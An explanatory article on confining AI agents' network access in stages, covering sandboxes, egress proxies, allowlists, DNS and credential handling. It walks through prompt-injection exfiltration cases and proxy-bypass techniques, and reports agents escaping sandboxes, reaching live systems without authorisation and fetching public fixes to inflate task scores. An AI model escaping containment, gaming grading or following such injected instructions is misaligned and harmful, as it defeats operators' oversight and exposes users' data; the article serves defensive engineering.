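# Widening AI agents' network access in stages

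## What can go wrong when an AI agent can reach the internet?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions through tools. A tool might be a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a web browser, or an API (an interface through which one program sends requests to another). Agents often need a network connection to do useful work, but every connection can leak data, expose the agent to hostile instructions, or let it act outside its task. Many companies therefore give their agents little or no network access at first and widen it in steps. Six cyber-security agencies from five countries recommend this approach in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026).

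Unlike a chatbot, which stops after it answers, an agent runs in a loop. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of the ways to attack agents, describes the loop as planning, selecting a tool, executing and updating state. For example, an agent fixing a failing software test reads the code, runs the test in the shell, reads the error message, edits a file and runs the test again, until the test passes or the budget runs out. Everything it reads, including text that strangers wrote, goes into the same stream of text that the model uses to choose its next action.

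Without a network, an AI agent has only its local files and what the model learned in training. Most software depends on packages, ready-made pieces of code that programmers download from public registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). An agent that can't reach the registry can't install a missing package. A connection also lets the agent read documentation newer than its training and live data such as prices or the state of a server. It can also fill in forms on websites, send email and buy things, which changes the outside world in a way that fetching information mostly doesn't.

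### What happens when an agent opens a connection

Suppose an agent needs a page from github.com, the site where many programmers keep their code. The agent's computer starts with the domain name, "github.com", which is a readable label for a machine with a numerical address. It sends the name to a directory service and gets the address back. This step is called a DNS lookup. The computer then connects to that address and sends a request in HTTP, the protocol of the web. Every HTTP request has a method. GET asks for a page, and HEAD and OPTIONS ask for information about one. POST, PUT and PATCH send or change data, and DELETE removes it.

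A GET request is meant for reading a page, but it can also send data, because it includes the page's address and an address can hold a lot of text. If an agent requests a page from an attacker's site and the page's name is the user's password, the attacker can read the password in the site's log.

Most web traffic is now encrypted, so someone intercepting the connection can usually see which domain the agent is contacting, but not the request method, the full URL or the contents.

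Operators control an agent's egress, the traffic leaving the environment it runs in, with a sandbox and a proxy. The sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, processes and networks the agent's code can touch. It forces egress through the proxy, a program that can allow, refuse, alter or record each request. The proxy usually permits only destinations on an allowlist and refuses everything else, a policy called default deny. Encryption limits what the proxy can check. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Network Proxy*, describes a read-only mode in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, that permits only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests. That mode disables SOCKS5, a general-purpose protocol for relaying connections, because the proxy can't look inside an encrypted tunnel to tell whether the agent is reading or sending.

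### Hijacking, hostile code and overreach

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in content an AI agent reads, to make it act against its user's wishes. Simon Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term, argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that this works because language models receive trusted and untrusted text as one sequence of tokens (the word fragments a model processes) and can't reliably tell where each instruction came from.

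Early prompt injections were blunt commands. The most effective ones now resemble the tricks con artists use on people, according to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). One email that researchers reported to the company in 2025 reads like a routine follow-up about a restructuring, but partway down is a statement that the reader's "assistant tool" has full authorization to submit an employee's name and address to a compliance system. When a user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails, the attack worked half the time. That rate is for one attack on an older product, not for agents in general, and OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses. Filters struggle with attacks like this because spotting such an email is about as hard as spotting a lie, often without the context that would expose it.

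Malicious code can do harm without persuading the agent of anything. According to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026), attackers published ten malicious versions of a popular code generator on npm in August 2026, all with valid provenance (a verifiable record of where a package came from). The security firm Aikido found, in *Popular code generator for TanStack Query hit by supply chain worm*, that the code stole credentials and spread itself to every other package the victim maintained. Such packages often steal credentials during installation, before any of the application's own code runs. *From Compromised Package to Cloud Breach* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign in which the packages stole credentials even when someone cancelled the install partway through. A careful human developer would make the same mistake as an agent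 that installs one of these packages.

The two dangers can combine. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, from October 2026, describes how a coding agent on a customer's machine was about to install a known malicious npm package. The instruction came from a file called AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder. Coding agents read files with that name on startup and follow the instructions in them, and a web page can save a file to Downloads without the user clicking anything. The firm, which sells protection against such attacks, blocked the install and later reproduced the attack on Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

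An agent can also go beyond its task with no attacker involved. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might disable security updates because they cause reboots. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task, and searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. It argues that more capable models make fewer plain errors but are better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

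An agent that can reach the internet may also be able to reach other people's computers. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in three cybersecurity evaluations. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) attributes this to a misconfigured third-party test environment that still had an internet connection. The researchers had removed the models' usual cyber safeguards, so the cases are weak evidence of how often an ordinary product would do this. OpenAI reported a more serious case the same month, in which its models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet.

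Most defences address only one of these dangers. Training a model to resist injection doesn't help against a poisoned package, and scanning packages doesn't help against an overeager agent. Limits on outbound traffic can help against all of them. GitHub's *Customize the firewall* gives both unexpected behaviour and malicious instructions as reasons for restricting Copilot's internet access.

### The lethal trifecta

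Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker who can get text in front of an agent with all three can tell it to collect the private data and send it out, a step known as exfiltration. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft.

Private data is often the reason for using an agent at all, and untrusted content can reach it by too many routes to block easily. Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* describes a 2025 attack on the coding tool Cursor that began with a customer-support email, which the company's software automatically turned into a work ticket. In the email, the attacker asked the agent to find a "rotten apple" in the code, described as a long string beginning with certain letters. The string was an access token, and the attacker disguised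 the request because models often refuse a plain request to steal one. Cursor advised connecting only to trusted content, which Willison thought was pretty difficult to do.

The remaining element is the route by which data can leave. In June 2026 OpenAI began a wide release of an optional ChatGPT setting that restricts this route. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting limits browsing to cached pages and turns off agent mode, among other things. It is meant to block the last stage of an attack, when the data would leave, but it doesn't stop injections from reaching the model. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, approved of the setting, mainly because it appears to use a fixed rule rather than an AI judge that a clever enough attack could also fool.

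The best evidence for a fixed rule comes from an exercise at Anthropic in February 2026. A researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code that looked like routine setup steps. One step was to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The model's own defences had little to detect because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have stopped this, meaning an egress rule that blocks the request regardless of intent and a sandbox that keeps the credentials out of reach.

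Not everyone thinks that one of the three must be removed. The Economist argued in 2025 that AI engineers should work like Victorian bridge builders, who built in redundancy because they didn't trust their iron. Willison replied that this approach works better for unreliable materials than for adversaries, because if one attack in a hundred gets through, someone will look for it. Anthropic layers its defences but also holds that the model layer isn't enough on its own, so the practical disagreement may be smaller than it sounds.

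Blocking an agent's outbound network access only protects against data theft. A hijacked agent can still delete files, write bad code or give its user a wrong answer.

### A bug report that steals a commit

OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, part of its Codex documentation, describes a small attack that shows where a network rule would act. A user asks Codex to fix a bug reported on GitHub. The report says that a script produces an error, and asks the reader to run it and provide the output. The one-line script first runs `git show HEAD`, which prints the latest commit, the most recent saved change to the code. It then passes that text to `curl`, a program that makes web requests, which sends it by POST to httpbin.org, a public testing service that stands in for the attacker's server. OpenAI describes the loss as the commit message. When the feature launched, Willison described it as the whole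 commit, which is closer to what the command prints, since the output normally includes the changed lines too.

By default, the cloud version of Codex has no internet access while the agent is working. The agent can't open the bug report, so it never sees the script. If the user pastes in the text, the agent may well run the script, but the request will fail.

Now suppose the user turns access on with OpenAI's preset allowlist, about seventy domains that developers commonly download from. The list includes github.com but not httpbin.org. The agent reads the report and runs the script as instructed. The injection has fully succeeded, but the script's request to httpbin.org fails, so the commit isn't sent. Depending on the design, the request fails either at the DNS lookup, because the environment won't translate the name into an address, or at the proxy, which checks the domain against the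 list.

Restricting HTTP methods would stop the attack a little later. If the user allows every domain but only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, the agent can reach httpbin.org but can't POST to it. This protection is weaker, because the attacker could rewrite the script to put the commit text in the URL of a GET request. If the user allows every domain and every method, the attack works as written.

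An agent restricted to an allowlist can still leak data if a permitted site accepts data from strangers. Willison records a case from January 2026 involving the email assistant Superhuman AI, which let messages load images from docs.google.com. Google Forms is on that domain and stores data sent in a GET request. An attacker used a hostile email to exploit this and send the contents of dozens of other messages to the attacker's own form.

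The same settings only partly protect against a poisoned package. The preset list includes npm, so they allow the malicious download, though they would block an upload to an unlisted server. But Codex's setup scripts, which install packages before the agent starts, run with full internet access. OpenAI removes secrets from the environment before the agent phase, according to its *Agent approvals & security*. That helps against a hijacked agent, but a package that steals credentials during setup would have access to both the secrets and the full internet.

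### Widening access in steps

Staged expansion means starting an agent with narrow access (package registries only, say), widening it when the agent meets a condition, called a gate, and narrowing it again if things go wrong. Anthropic splits the risk of a deployment into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training and safeguards reduce the likelihood, while wider access raises the possible damage. The company writes that it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have rejected out of hand a year earlier.

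Access can widen in four ways, including more destinations and more kinds of action. Hostile text might come from any new destination, and data might be sent there. New kinds of action include sending email as well as reading it. Anthropic notes that a company can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more broadly than one that writes to live systems.

A company can also give the same agent to more users, who may be less expert and bring more varied tasks. Claude Code's typical user is a developer who can read a shell command and judge whether it is dangerous. Anthropic doesn't expect that of the office workers who use Claude Cowork, its agent for general work, so it gave Cowork a stricter boundary.

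The last way to widen an agent's access is to require less human approval. An agent might ask before every new connection, only before unusual ones, or never. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list outbound network traffic among the actions that should wait for human approval when an error would have serious consequences.

These four can change independently, and tightening one can compensate for loosening another. For example, Anthropic publishes a ready-made container for Claude Code with a tight perimeter so that the agent can run unattended inside it. Because the four can vary separately, it's hard to rank agents from least to most access. An agent that reads the whole web while a person watches has more destinations than one that works alone all night with permission to write to a single server, but it isn't obviously more dangerous.

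## How is an agent's outbound traffic confined and checked?

The operating system forces an agent's traffic through a proxy by removing every other route out of the sandbox.

### One package install, step by step

Suppose Claude Code is working on a developer's laptop with its sandbox on, and it runs `npm install express` to fetch a popular web framework. The developer has already put the npm registry, registry.npmjs.org, on the allowlist. According to Anthropic's documentation for the sandbox, the request goes roughly like this:

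1. Claude Code compares the text of the command with the developer's permission rules. Nothing has run yet, so this check can only catch what the text reveals.
2. The operating system starts the command inside the sandbox. There it can write to the project folder and a temporary folder, but it has no direct route to the network.
3. npm reads an environment variable (a setting that programs inherit when they start) containing the proxy's address. It connects to the proxy and sends a CONNECT request, which names the registry and asks for a tunnel to it.
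4. The proxy compares that name with its lists of denied and allowed domains. If the name is on neither list, the command waits for a decision.
5. The proxy looks up the registry's numerical address. It refuses the connection if the name leads only to local addresses, such as the laptop itself.
6. The proxy opens the connection. npm and the registry set up encryption with each other through the tunnel, and the package comes back the same way. The proxy passes the encrypted data along without reading it.
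7. npm unpacks the files into the project folder and runs the package's install script, if it has one. The script is in the same sandbox, so any connection it makes starts again at step 3.

If a poisoned package's script tries to reach an unlisted server, the proxy returns an HTTP 403 ("forbidden") error. But none of the seven steps checks the package itself for malicious code.

### Closing every other route

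Step 3 relies on npm using the proxy variable. Most programs do, but the variable doesn't force them to. *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy*, by the engineer simedw, shows that a few lines of Python can bypass the proxy by opening a connection directly.

Moving the agent to a network with no route to the outside is better, but it still leaves gaps. simedw's example uses Docker, which runs containers (lightweight isolated environments). Docker's "internal" networks have no default route to the internet, but they still give each container a DNS service. The agent can also reach any port the proxy exposes, and possibly services on the host machine. IPv6, the newer internet addressing system, needs its own rules because the usual IPv4 rules don't apply to it.

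In the production system that simedw describes, each agent run gets its own virtual network, and the firewall allows traffic only to the proxy's address and port. The containers still have the proxy variables so that ordinary programs can find the proxy, but the security doesn't depend on them.

Claude Code does something similar on a laptop with tools from the operating system. On Linux, the program bubblewrap starts each command in a separate network namespace, a private set of network connections with no link to the real network. A small relay program carries traffic from there to the proxy. On macOS, Apple's Seatbelt framework blocks all connections except the one to the proxy. Programs that ignore the proxy variable, such as plain `ssh` and most database drivers, therefore can't connect at all, even to a permitted host.

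OpenAI's Codex also uses Seatbelt on macOS. On Linux it combines bubblewrap with seccomp, which limits what a program can ask the core of the operating system to do, and on Windows it uses its own sandbox. Network access and the proxy are separate settings, both off by default. If a user turns on network access without also turning on the proxy, commands get unrestricted direct access to the network.

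An agent shouldn't be able to reach the system that enforces its egress rules. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained groups of agents that had administrator rights inside their sandboxes and could rewrite almost any file there. The researchers considered having the sandbox verify its own checking tools, but rejected this as circular because the agent could tamper with the tools that did the verifying. They instead trusted nothing inside the sandbox and put the egress rules in a proxy and a network policy outside it.

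Limiting an agent's network access also requires limiting its file access. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that without file isolation, a hijacked agent could easily escape the sandbox and gain network access. For example, it could edit a startup file that the user's shell later runs outside the sandbox. Local sockets, which connect programs on one machine, can also let an agent escape. A command that can reach Docker's socket effectively controls the host.

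Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. It covers shell commands but not the tools Claude uses to fetch web pages and edit files, which follow permission rules instead. When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude may try to rerun it outside the sandbox, usually with approval from a person or a reviewing model, though an administrator can disable these retries. For one boundary around everything, Anthropic advises running the whole program in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime.

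### What the proxy can read

A firewall, a proxy that checks only names and a proxy that decrypts traffic can read very different amounts of the same npm request:

| Part of the request | Firewall | Name-only proxy | Decrypting proxy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Numerical address and port | yes | yes | yes |
| Domain (registry.npmjs.org) | no | yes | yes |
| Method (GET) | no | no | yes |
| Path (/express) | no | no | yes |
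| Login token | no | no | yes |
| Contents, in both directions | no | no | yes |

Claude Code's proxy checks only domain names by default. This is simple and keeps the traffic private, but allowing a domain allows any request to it. For instance, npm publishes packages by sending a PUT request to the same registry it installs them from. A hijacked agent with an attacker's npm token could publish stolen files as a new package, and a proxy that checks only domain names couldn't distinguish this from an install.

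The site name may also be misleading, because the program making the request supplies it. Anthropic warns about domain fronting, which exploits hosting networks that serve many websites from the same machines. A program gives the proxy the name of a permitted site, then asks for a different site inside the encrypted connection.

A decrypting proxy closes these gaps by posing as the registry. It shows npm a certificate (a file used to prove a server's identity) that it has made itself, decrypts the request and checks it. Then it opens a second encrypted connection to the real registry. It can allow downloads and refuse uploads, or allow one path and refuse another. Codex's read-only mode depends on decryption and, according to OpenAI's guide to the proxy, *network proxy*, blocks all HTTPS tunnels without it. Since most of the web is encrypted, read-only access without decryption isn't much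 use.

The proxy reduces privacy because it handles everything in readable form, including source code, passwords and personal data. Anyone who runs the proxy or breaks into it can read all of it.

Programs also have to accept the proxy's certificates, and different programming languages look for them in different places. simedw sets five variables to cover them. If one is missing, some program will fail with a certificate error, and the agent may respond by turning certificate checks off. That may not let the agent bypass the proxy, but the same setting can end up in code the agent writes for its user. Some programs accept only one particular certificate and may not work through a decrypting proxy at all.

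Running a proxy that takes apart and rebuilds every connection also adds complexity. When a model's reply broke off midway, simedw's proxy closed the connection without sending an error, and Anthropic's software hung waiting for more. The proxy now inserts an error message before closing. simedw still found the proxy worthwhile, partly because it also handles billing and tracing.

Checking domain names is probably enough for an agent that only needs public web pages and holds no secrets. Decrypting the agent's traffic is most justified when a permitted site accepts uploads and the agent has something worth stealing.

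### DNS and internal addresses

A DNS lookup can leak data before any web request happens. If a command looks up "my-password.attacker.example", the query reaches the name server for attacker.example, where the attacker can read the password. A proxy that checks only web requests would miss this.

simedw's solution is to have no DNS in the sandbox. Programs pass the name to the proxy, which does the lookup itself. In Claude Code's sandbox, likewise, a program that tries to look up a name on its own gets an error.

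If the proxy does the lookup, it can also check the numerical address a name resolves to. A domain's owner chooses that address and can pick one inside someone else's network. The most dangerous is probably 169.254.169.254, the metadata address, where a cloud machine can get information about itself. On Amazon's cloud, this can include temporary credentials for the machine's account. An attacker who controls a permitted domain could point it at that address, and a proxy that checked only the name would allow the request.

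Products differ in which addresses they block. OpenAI's Codex proxy refuses local and private addresses by default, even for hostnames on the allowlist. Docker's sandboxes for agents also block private networks and the local machine by default. Claude Code refuses the metadata address but lets a permitted company hostname resolve to a private address, so developers can reach internal servers. Its address check is fairly new. Before version 2.1.284, the proxy connected to any address a permitted hostname resolved to.

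An attacker can also change the address a domain points to between the check and the connection, which is called DNS rebinding. The domain first points to a harmless public server, then to an internal one. simedw's proxy prevents this by connecting to the address it checked. OpenAI says that Codex's check reduces the risk without eliminating it, because Codex doesn't force the connection to use the checked address. OpenAI recommends adding controls at a lower level of the network where hostile DNS is a realistic threat.

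The model's own judgement is a poor substitute for these checks. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, 2026) built a test web application around a language model and tried to manipulate the model into making requests it shouldn't, such as requests to internal services. Across five scenarios, susceptibility varied a lot between the seven models they tested. An operator who relied on the model's judgement could therefore become more exposed just by switching models.

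### Keeping credentials out of the sandbox

If the package in the example were private, npm would need a token to download it, and any install script could read a token placed in the sandbox. By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read most of the computer, including files that hold credentials. It has no built-in list of credentials to protect, so the user has to name them.

Alternatively, the proxy can hold the token. In Anthropic's version, the command gets a placeholder, and the proxy replaces it with the real token when a request leaves for a host the user has chosen. Someone who steals the placeholder can't use it to log in from elsewhere. If the user doesn't choose any hosts, the proxy does this for every permitted host, which weakens the protection.

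This only works with decryption, an experimental feature in Claude Code, because the token is inside the encrypted request. Without decryption, the setup fails safely because the registry receives the placeholder and rejects the login. For some services, replacing the placeholder isn't enough. Amazon's cloud, for example, requires a signature calculated from both the secret key and the contents of the request, so the proxy has to sign the request again with the real key.

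A hijacked agent can still misuse a token that it can't see, because the proxy will attach the token to any request that the rules permit. The proxy therefore needs to check what the agent is trying to do as well as where it is connecting. Claude Code's web version has a separate proxy for git, the program that developers use to track and share code. Anthropic says this proxy adds the GitHub token only after checking, for example, that the agent is pushing changes only to the branch set for the session.

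### A separate route to the model

In the npm example, only the command was in the sandbox. If the whole agent is in the sandbox, it also needs a connection to the company that runs its model. Docker gives a sample policy that permits only package sites, but warns that this policy would cut a coding agent off from its model.

Adding the model provider to the allowlist can also give an agent access to file storage, web search and code execution, because some providers offer these through the same API. The agent could store a file with the provider for another agent to collect, or use the provider's search tool to fetch a page that the proxy would have blocked.

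*Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) describes SplitBench, a system for testing coding agents without letting them tamper with their own scores. The agent's traffic can leave by at most two routes. A relay carries requests to the model and adds the provider's key, so the agent never holds it. By default, the relay forwards only requests to run the model, which rules out storage and search. All other traffic goes through a proxy, and only to domains the task allows.

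SplitBench's proxy checks traffic without decrypting it. It refuses names that lead to internal addresses, and connections where the server name, which is readable in the opening message of the encrypted exchange, doesn't match the destination. A firewall behind the relay and the proxy keeps both from reaching the host machine and private networks, even if an attacker takes them over. Houlamy and colleagues acknowledge that permitting a domain still gives the agent access to the whole service, and suggest checking individual requests as future work.

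The researchers also had an AI model make 360 attempts to cheat the system, and none of the completed attempts succeeded through a flaw in SplitBench itself. This is good evidence for the grading but little evidence for the network controls, because the researchers told the attacker to leave the relay and proxy alone and reviewed that code separately.

### Rules for individual requests

Zarov and colleagues needed finer rules because their agents were finding the answers online. Some of their training tasks were to fix bugs in open-source projects when a fix was already public. In one set of tasks, the researchers removed the fix from the agents' copy of the project. In 24 of the next 66 sessions they checked, the agents downloaded the project or the fix from GitHub instead. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, and the others scored 0.05.

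Some tasks had to download code and packages during setup, so the researchers couldn't always turn off the network. Instead, they gave each sandbox its own policy, an ordered list of rules that allow or deny requests by host, path and method. A proxy applies these rules first, then presets for common registries such as npm and PyPI, and refuses any request that none of them cover. Because the proxy decrypts traffic and checks every request, a rule can block one package without blocking the whole registry.

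The order of the rules matters because a registry can also give an agent the answer to its task. The public registry for Go, a programming language, will serve later versions of the project that the agent is supposed to fix, so the researchers put rules denying that project and its copies ahead of the preset that allows the registry. In Codex the order makes no difference, because a rule that denies a domain always overrides one that allows it.

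When the Avalon-M1 proxy refuses a request, it sends back a 403 error with the reason, so the program fails at once instead of hanging. The Codex proxy does much the same, with a code showing, for example, whether the domain or the method was the problem. An agent that knows why a request failed can look for a permitted alternative or ask for access, but it could also look for a way around the rule.

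The proxy also has an audit mode, in which it logs the requests that a policy would refuse but lets them through. An operator can use this to see which legitimate requests a stricter policy would block. The new restrictions don't protect anything until the operator enforces them.

A policy can also change during a session. Setup might need broad access to download a project, while the agent that starts afterwards needs much less. If the proxy applied the new rules only to new connections, a tunnel opened during setup could stay open and the agent might be able to use it. The Avalon-M1 system closes every connection that began under the old policy, including tunnels still waiting for a reply. Once they are closed, it reports that the new policy is in force, and the agent then runs its first command. The same precaution makes sense whenever an operator narrows an agent's access partway through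 a task.

### Testing the sandbox before the agent starts

Restrictions can fail without anyone noticing. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes a bug, since fixed, in the open-source package that Claude Code's sandbox is built on. If the policy listed no permitted domains, which ought to be the strictest setting, the package didn't properly enforce the network restrictions. Zarov and colleagues found that a sandbox for running agents' finished programs had always failed to start, and the grading software had carried on without it. By default, Claude Code also runs commands unprotected if its sandbox can't start.

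Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, guard against this in Boundary-Bench, which measures how coding agents perform under the kinds of restrictions that companies impose. In its strictest setup, a proxy permits 205 domains and a firewall rule blocks any traffic from the agent that tries to avoid the proxy. The agent runs as an ordinary user without the rights to change either. Before each session, a set of probes tests the sandbox in three ways:

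- Direct probes try each forbidden operation and confirm that it fails.
- Adversarial probes try to get around the restrictions, for instance by connecting to a numerical address or an unusual port, or from a program that another program started.
- Enablement probes confirm that permitted operations still work.

For the npm example, this would mean trying to reach an unlisted site by name and then by IP address, trying again from a child process, and checking that the registry responds. The last check matters because a sandbox with a broken connection would pass the others. A direct probe would probably have caught the bug in Anthropic's package.

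If a required probe fails, Boundary-Bench discards the sandbox and starts a new one, so the agent never runs in an environment that failed the test. Security engineers call this failing closed.

Failing closed is harder once the agent is running, because the agent may be able to cause the failure. Zarov and colleagues chose not to stop grading when their sandbox failed, since an agent could then break the sandbox on purpose to avoid a bad grade. Boundary-Bench's probes avoid this problem by finishing before the agent starts, but they can't detect a restriction that stops working later.

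## What are the steps between no access and the open web?

Companies name their network settings differently, but most fit one of eight access levels. The table lists these levels roughly from least access to most.

| Access level | Work it makes possible | What can still leak | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No network | Editing and testing code with software already on the machine | Whatever the agent sends to its model or code host | Claude Code on the web, set to None |
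| Network during setup only | The same, after a script has installed the project's packages | Anything a malicious package can read during setup | Codex cloud, by default |
| Package registries | Installing a missing package halfway through a task | Data uploaded to a registry or to another site on the preset list | Claude Code on the web, by default |
| Named domains, read-only | Reading chosen documentation and data sources | Data written into the addresses of requests | Codex cloud with a custom allowlist and only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS |
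| Cached pages | Research that doesn't need the latest version of a page | Search terms, to the company that runs the cache | ChatGPT in Lockdown Mode |
| Live pages whose exact address is already public | Reading current news and documentation | Small amounts of data, through the choice of pages | ChatGPT opening a link on its own |
| The open web | Using any public page or API | Anything the agent can read | Claude Code on the web, set to Full |
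| Logged-in sites | Sending email, booking and buying in the user's name | Anything in the user's accounts as well | ChatGPT's agent mode |

The order is approximate. Cached pages give an agent far more to read than a list of package registries does, but the agent can read them without contacting any outside website. If the table ranked the levels only by how much can leak, cached pages would come soon after no network.

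An agent can also have two levels of access at once. In the version of Codex that runs on a developer's laptop, shell commands have no network access by default, while the web search tool reads cached pages. OpenAI says users can switch to live search without giving shell commands network access.

### No network, or network only during setup

An agent with no network can still fix a bug and run the tests if everything the project needs is already on the machine. Claude Code on the web, which runs on Anthropic's servers, starts each session on a fresh virtual machine (a simulated computer) with common programming languages, test tools and databases. Some traffic still leaves the machine at the lowest access level, None. According to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, at every access level Claude Code can reach the model and GitHub operations go through their own proxy.

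Even at the None level, GitHub access may be enough for a leak. Claude's built-in GitHub tools can read issues and post comments. On a public project, strangers can write the issues and read the comments, so an agent hijacked by an issue could in principle publish private data in a comment. Anthropic reduces this risk by letting the tools reach only the repositories (projects stored on GitHub) that the user has attached to the session. The risk is probably greatest when a session has both a private and a public repository attached.

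Other products have similar exceptions. Docker's *Manage cloud network policy* warns that a "deny-all" default for its cloud sandboxes still permits destinations that other applicable rules allow, which can include network access declared in the agent's own configuration. Amazon's coding agent Kiro has a more accurate name for its lowest level, which Kiro's *Internet Access* lists as "Connections access only" because the sandbox has to copy code from GitHub or GitLab and send changes back.

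Many projects need packages that aren't on the machine. Codex cloud is online during setup but offline by default while the agent works, so the agent can't add a package it later finds it needs.

In Claude Code on the web, the environment's network level also applies to the setup script, so the script can't install packages from registries at None. Anthropic saves a copy of the disk after setup and reuses it for later sessions, but changing the permitted hosts triggers a new setup. As a result, a user apparently can't install packages at the Trusted level and keep them after switching to None.

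The saved copy makes later sessions start faster. But if it contained a poisoned package, every new session would too until the next rebuild, which happens after about seven days, or sooner if someone changes the script or the permitted hosts.

### Package registries and named domains

At the next level, the agent can install packages while it works. Most companies offer a preset allowlist for this because, as OpenAI notes, finding the right domains by hand can take some trial and error.

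The presets cover much more than registries. Codex's "Common dependencies" preset includes azure.com and google.com. Trusted, the default level for Claude Code on the web, permits well over a hundred domains. One entry covers every subdomain of amazonaws.com, where customers of Amazon's cloud store files and run services. The list also includes Sentry and Datadog, monitoring services which collect data from other people's programs.

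The recommended list for Copilot's firewall is closer to what the agent needs to install software. According to GitHub, it covers operating-system packages, container images, programming-language registries, certificate authorities and the sites that supply web browsers for testing. The firewall also always permits the hosts Copilot uses to work with GitHub.

GitHub's *Network Permissions* describes a narrower option for Agentic Workflows, a GitHub system for running agents as automated jobs. A developer can permit the package sites for one language, such as Python, and add individual domains. An agent working on a Python project then has no access to Ruby's registry, which it doesn't need.

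Users can also write their own allowlists. Claude Code on the web calls this level Custom and lets them choose whether to keep the default domains. Codex's nearest equivalent is a preset called None, which starts with an empty allowlist. None means something different in Claude Code, where it turns off the session's network. Codex calls that setting Off.

The same entry can also mean different things in different products. In Copilot's firewall, "example.com" permits that domain and all its subdomains. In the laptop version of Codex, it permits only example.com itself unless the user adds a wildcard to include subdomains. Someone who copies a list from Codex to Copilot could therefore permit far more than they intended. Copilot also accepts full web addresses, so a company can permit one project's folder on its package server without permitting the others.

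Codex cloud users who need only documentation and public data can allow only a short list of sites and limit requests to read-only methods. This is fairly restrictive, because any data hidden in the address of a GET request could go only to a listed site.

Central control over these lists has come slowly. In July 2025 GitHub let each repository's settings add hosts to Copilot's allowlist, drop the recommended list or turn the firewall off. It added organisation-wide versions of these controls in April 2026, according to its *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026). An organisation can now stop its repositories from adding their own entries, but by default each repository still decides. Administrators of Claude Code on the web can share a ready-made environment with everyone but can't push one allowlist to every member's environments.

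OpenAI uses a mixture of these levels for its own staff. In May 2026 it published sample settings that permit its own domains and a Microsoft login page, block the text-sharing site pastebin.com, and restrict web search to cached pages. Its list of permitted domains is much shorter than the preset that OpenAI gives its customers, but employees' agents can reach unfamiliar domains with approval.

### Why an approved domain isn't a safe one

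An allowlist entry identifies a website, but not who wrote a particular page, who will receive an upload, or where a link finally leads.

Many legitimate sites automatically redirect visitors to another address, so a link can start on an approved domain and end on an attacker's. Checking only the first address misses this. Redirects are less of a problem for a proxy that checks every connection, because the redirected request has to include the new domain and the proxy can block it.

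Sites that host other people's content are harder to deal with because trusted and untrusted material share a domain. GitHub, for example, hosts trusted projects alongside anything strangers upload. Docker's *Network policies* warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com lets an agent reach all of that content, and that the agent could also send data out through it.

A company's own domain can have the same weakness. In January 2026 the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated an attack on Claude Cowork, which at the time allowed traffic only to listed domains. As Willison describes it, the list included Anthropic's API, which also stores files, so a hijacked agent could upload the user's files to the attacker's account for the attacker to collect later. Allowing Anthropic's domain was reasonable, but the rule checked only the destination and not whose account received the files.

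Some entries are mistakes, or become mistakes later. Willison records that the default list for the browser in Antigravity, a coding tool from Google, included a public service for capturing and inspecting web requests. Salesforce had approved a domain for displaying images and then let its registration expire. Researchers bought the domain and showed that Salesforce's agent would send customer data to it. Operators therefore need to review old entries as well as new ones.

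Limiting an agent to reading doesn't prevent leaks either, because the address of a request can carry data out without the user noticing. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that automatically read web page previews, including titles and descriptions. Hostile instructions in the previews made the agent leak private data through outbound requests in about 89% of 480 runs, even when its final answer looked harmless. The agent used a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, so the rate is weak evidence about today's strongest models. Still, the test shows that reviewing an agent's answers isn't a reliable way to spot leaks.

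Allowlists are still useful because they block most destinations. An attacker who wants to steal data has to find a permitted service that will accept the data and let the attacker retrieve it. A sensible test for a new domain is whether it would matter if a stranger with an account there received every file the agent can read. If it would, the operator can permit a single path, check which account each request uses, or keep the sensitive files out of the sandbox.

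### Cached pages and Lockdown Mode

A cache removes the need to trust a website, because the agent never contacts it. The agent instead reads a copy of the page already saved by a company's crawler, a program that visits and copies web pages. An attacker who owns the site receives no request from the agent, so they can't receive stolen data hidden in the requested web address.

Cached search misses some pages and returns outdated copies of others. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* recommends it for general research on stable topics, and live search or an uploaded document when the latest information matters. The cache may lack pages that are new, rarely visited, behind a login or on sites that refuse crawlers. OpenAI doesn't promise to refresh any given page on a schedule. The results may not show when the crawler saved a page, so they can't prove what it contained on a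 particular date.

Cached pages can still contain hostile instructions, so caching is a weaker defence if the same agent can also send email.

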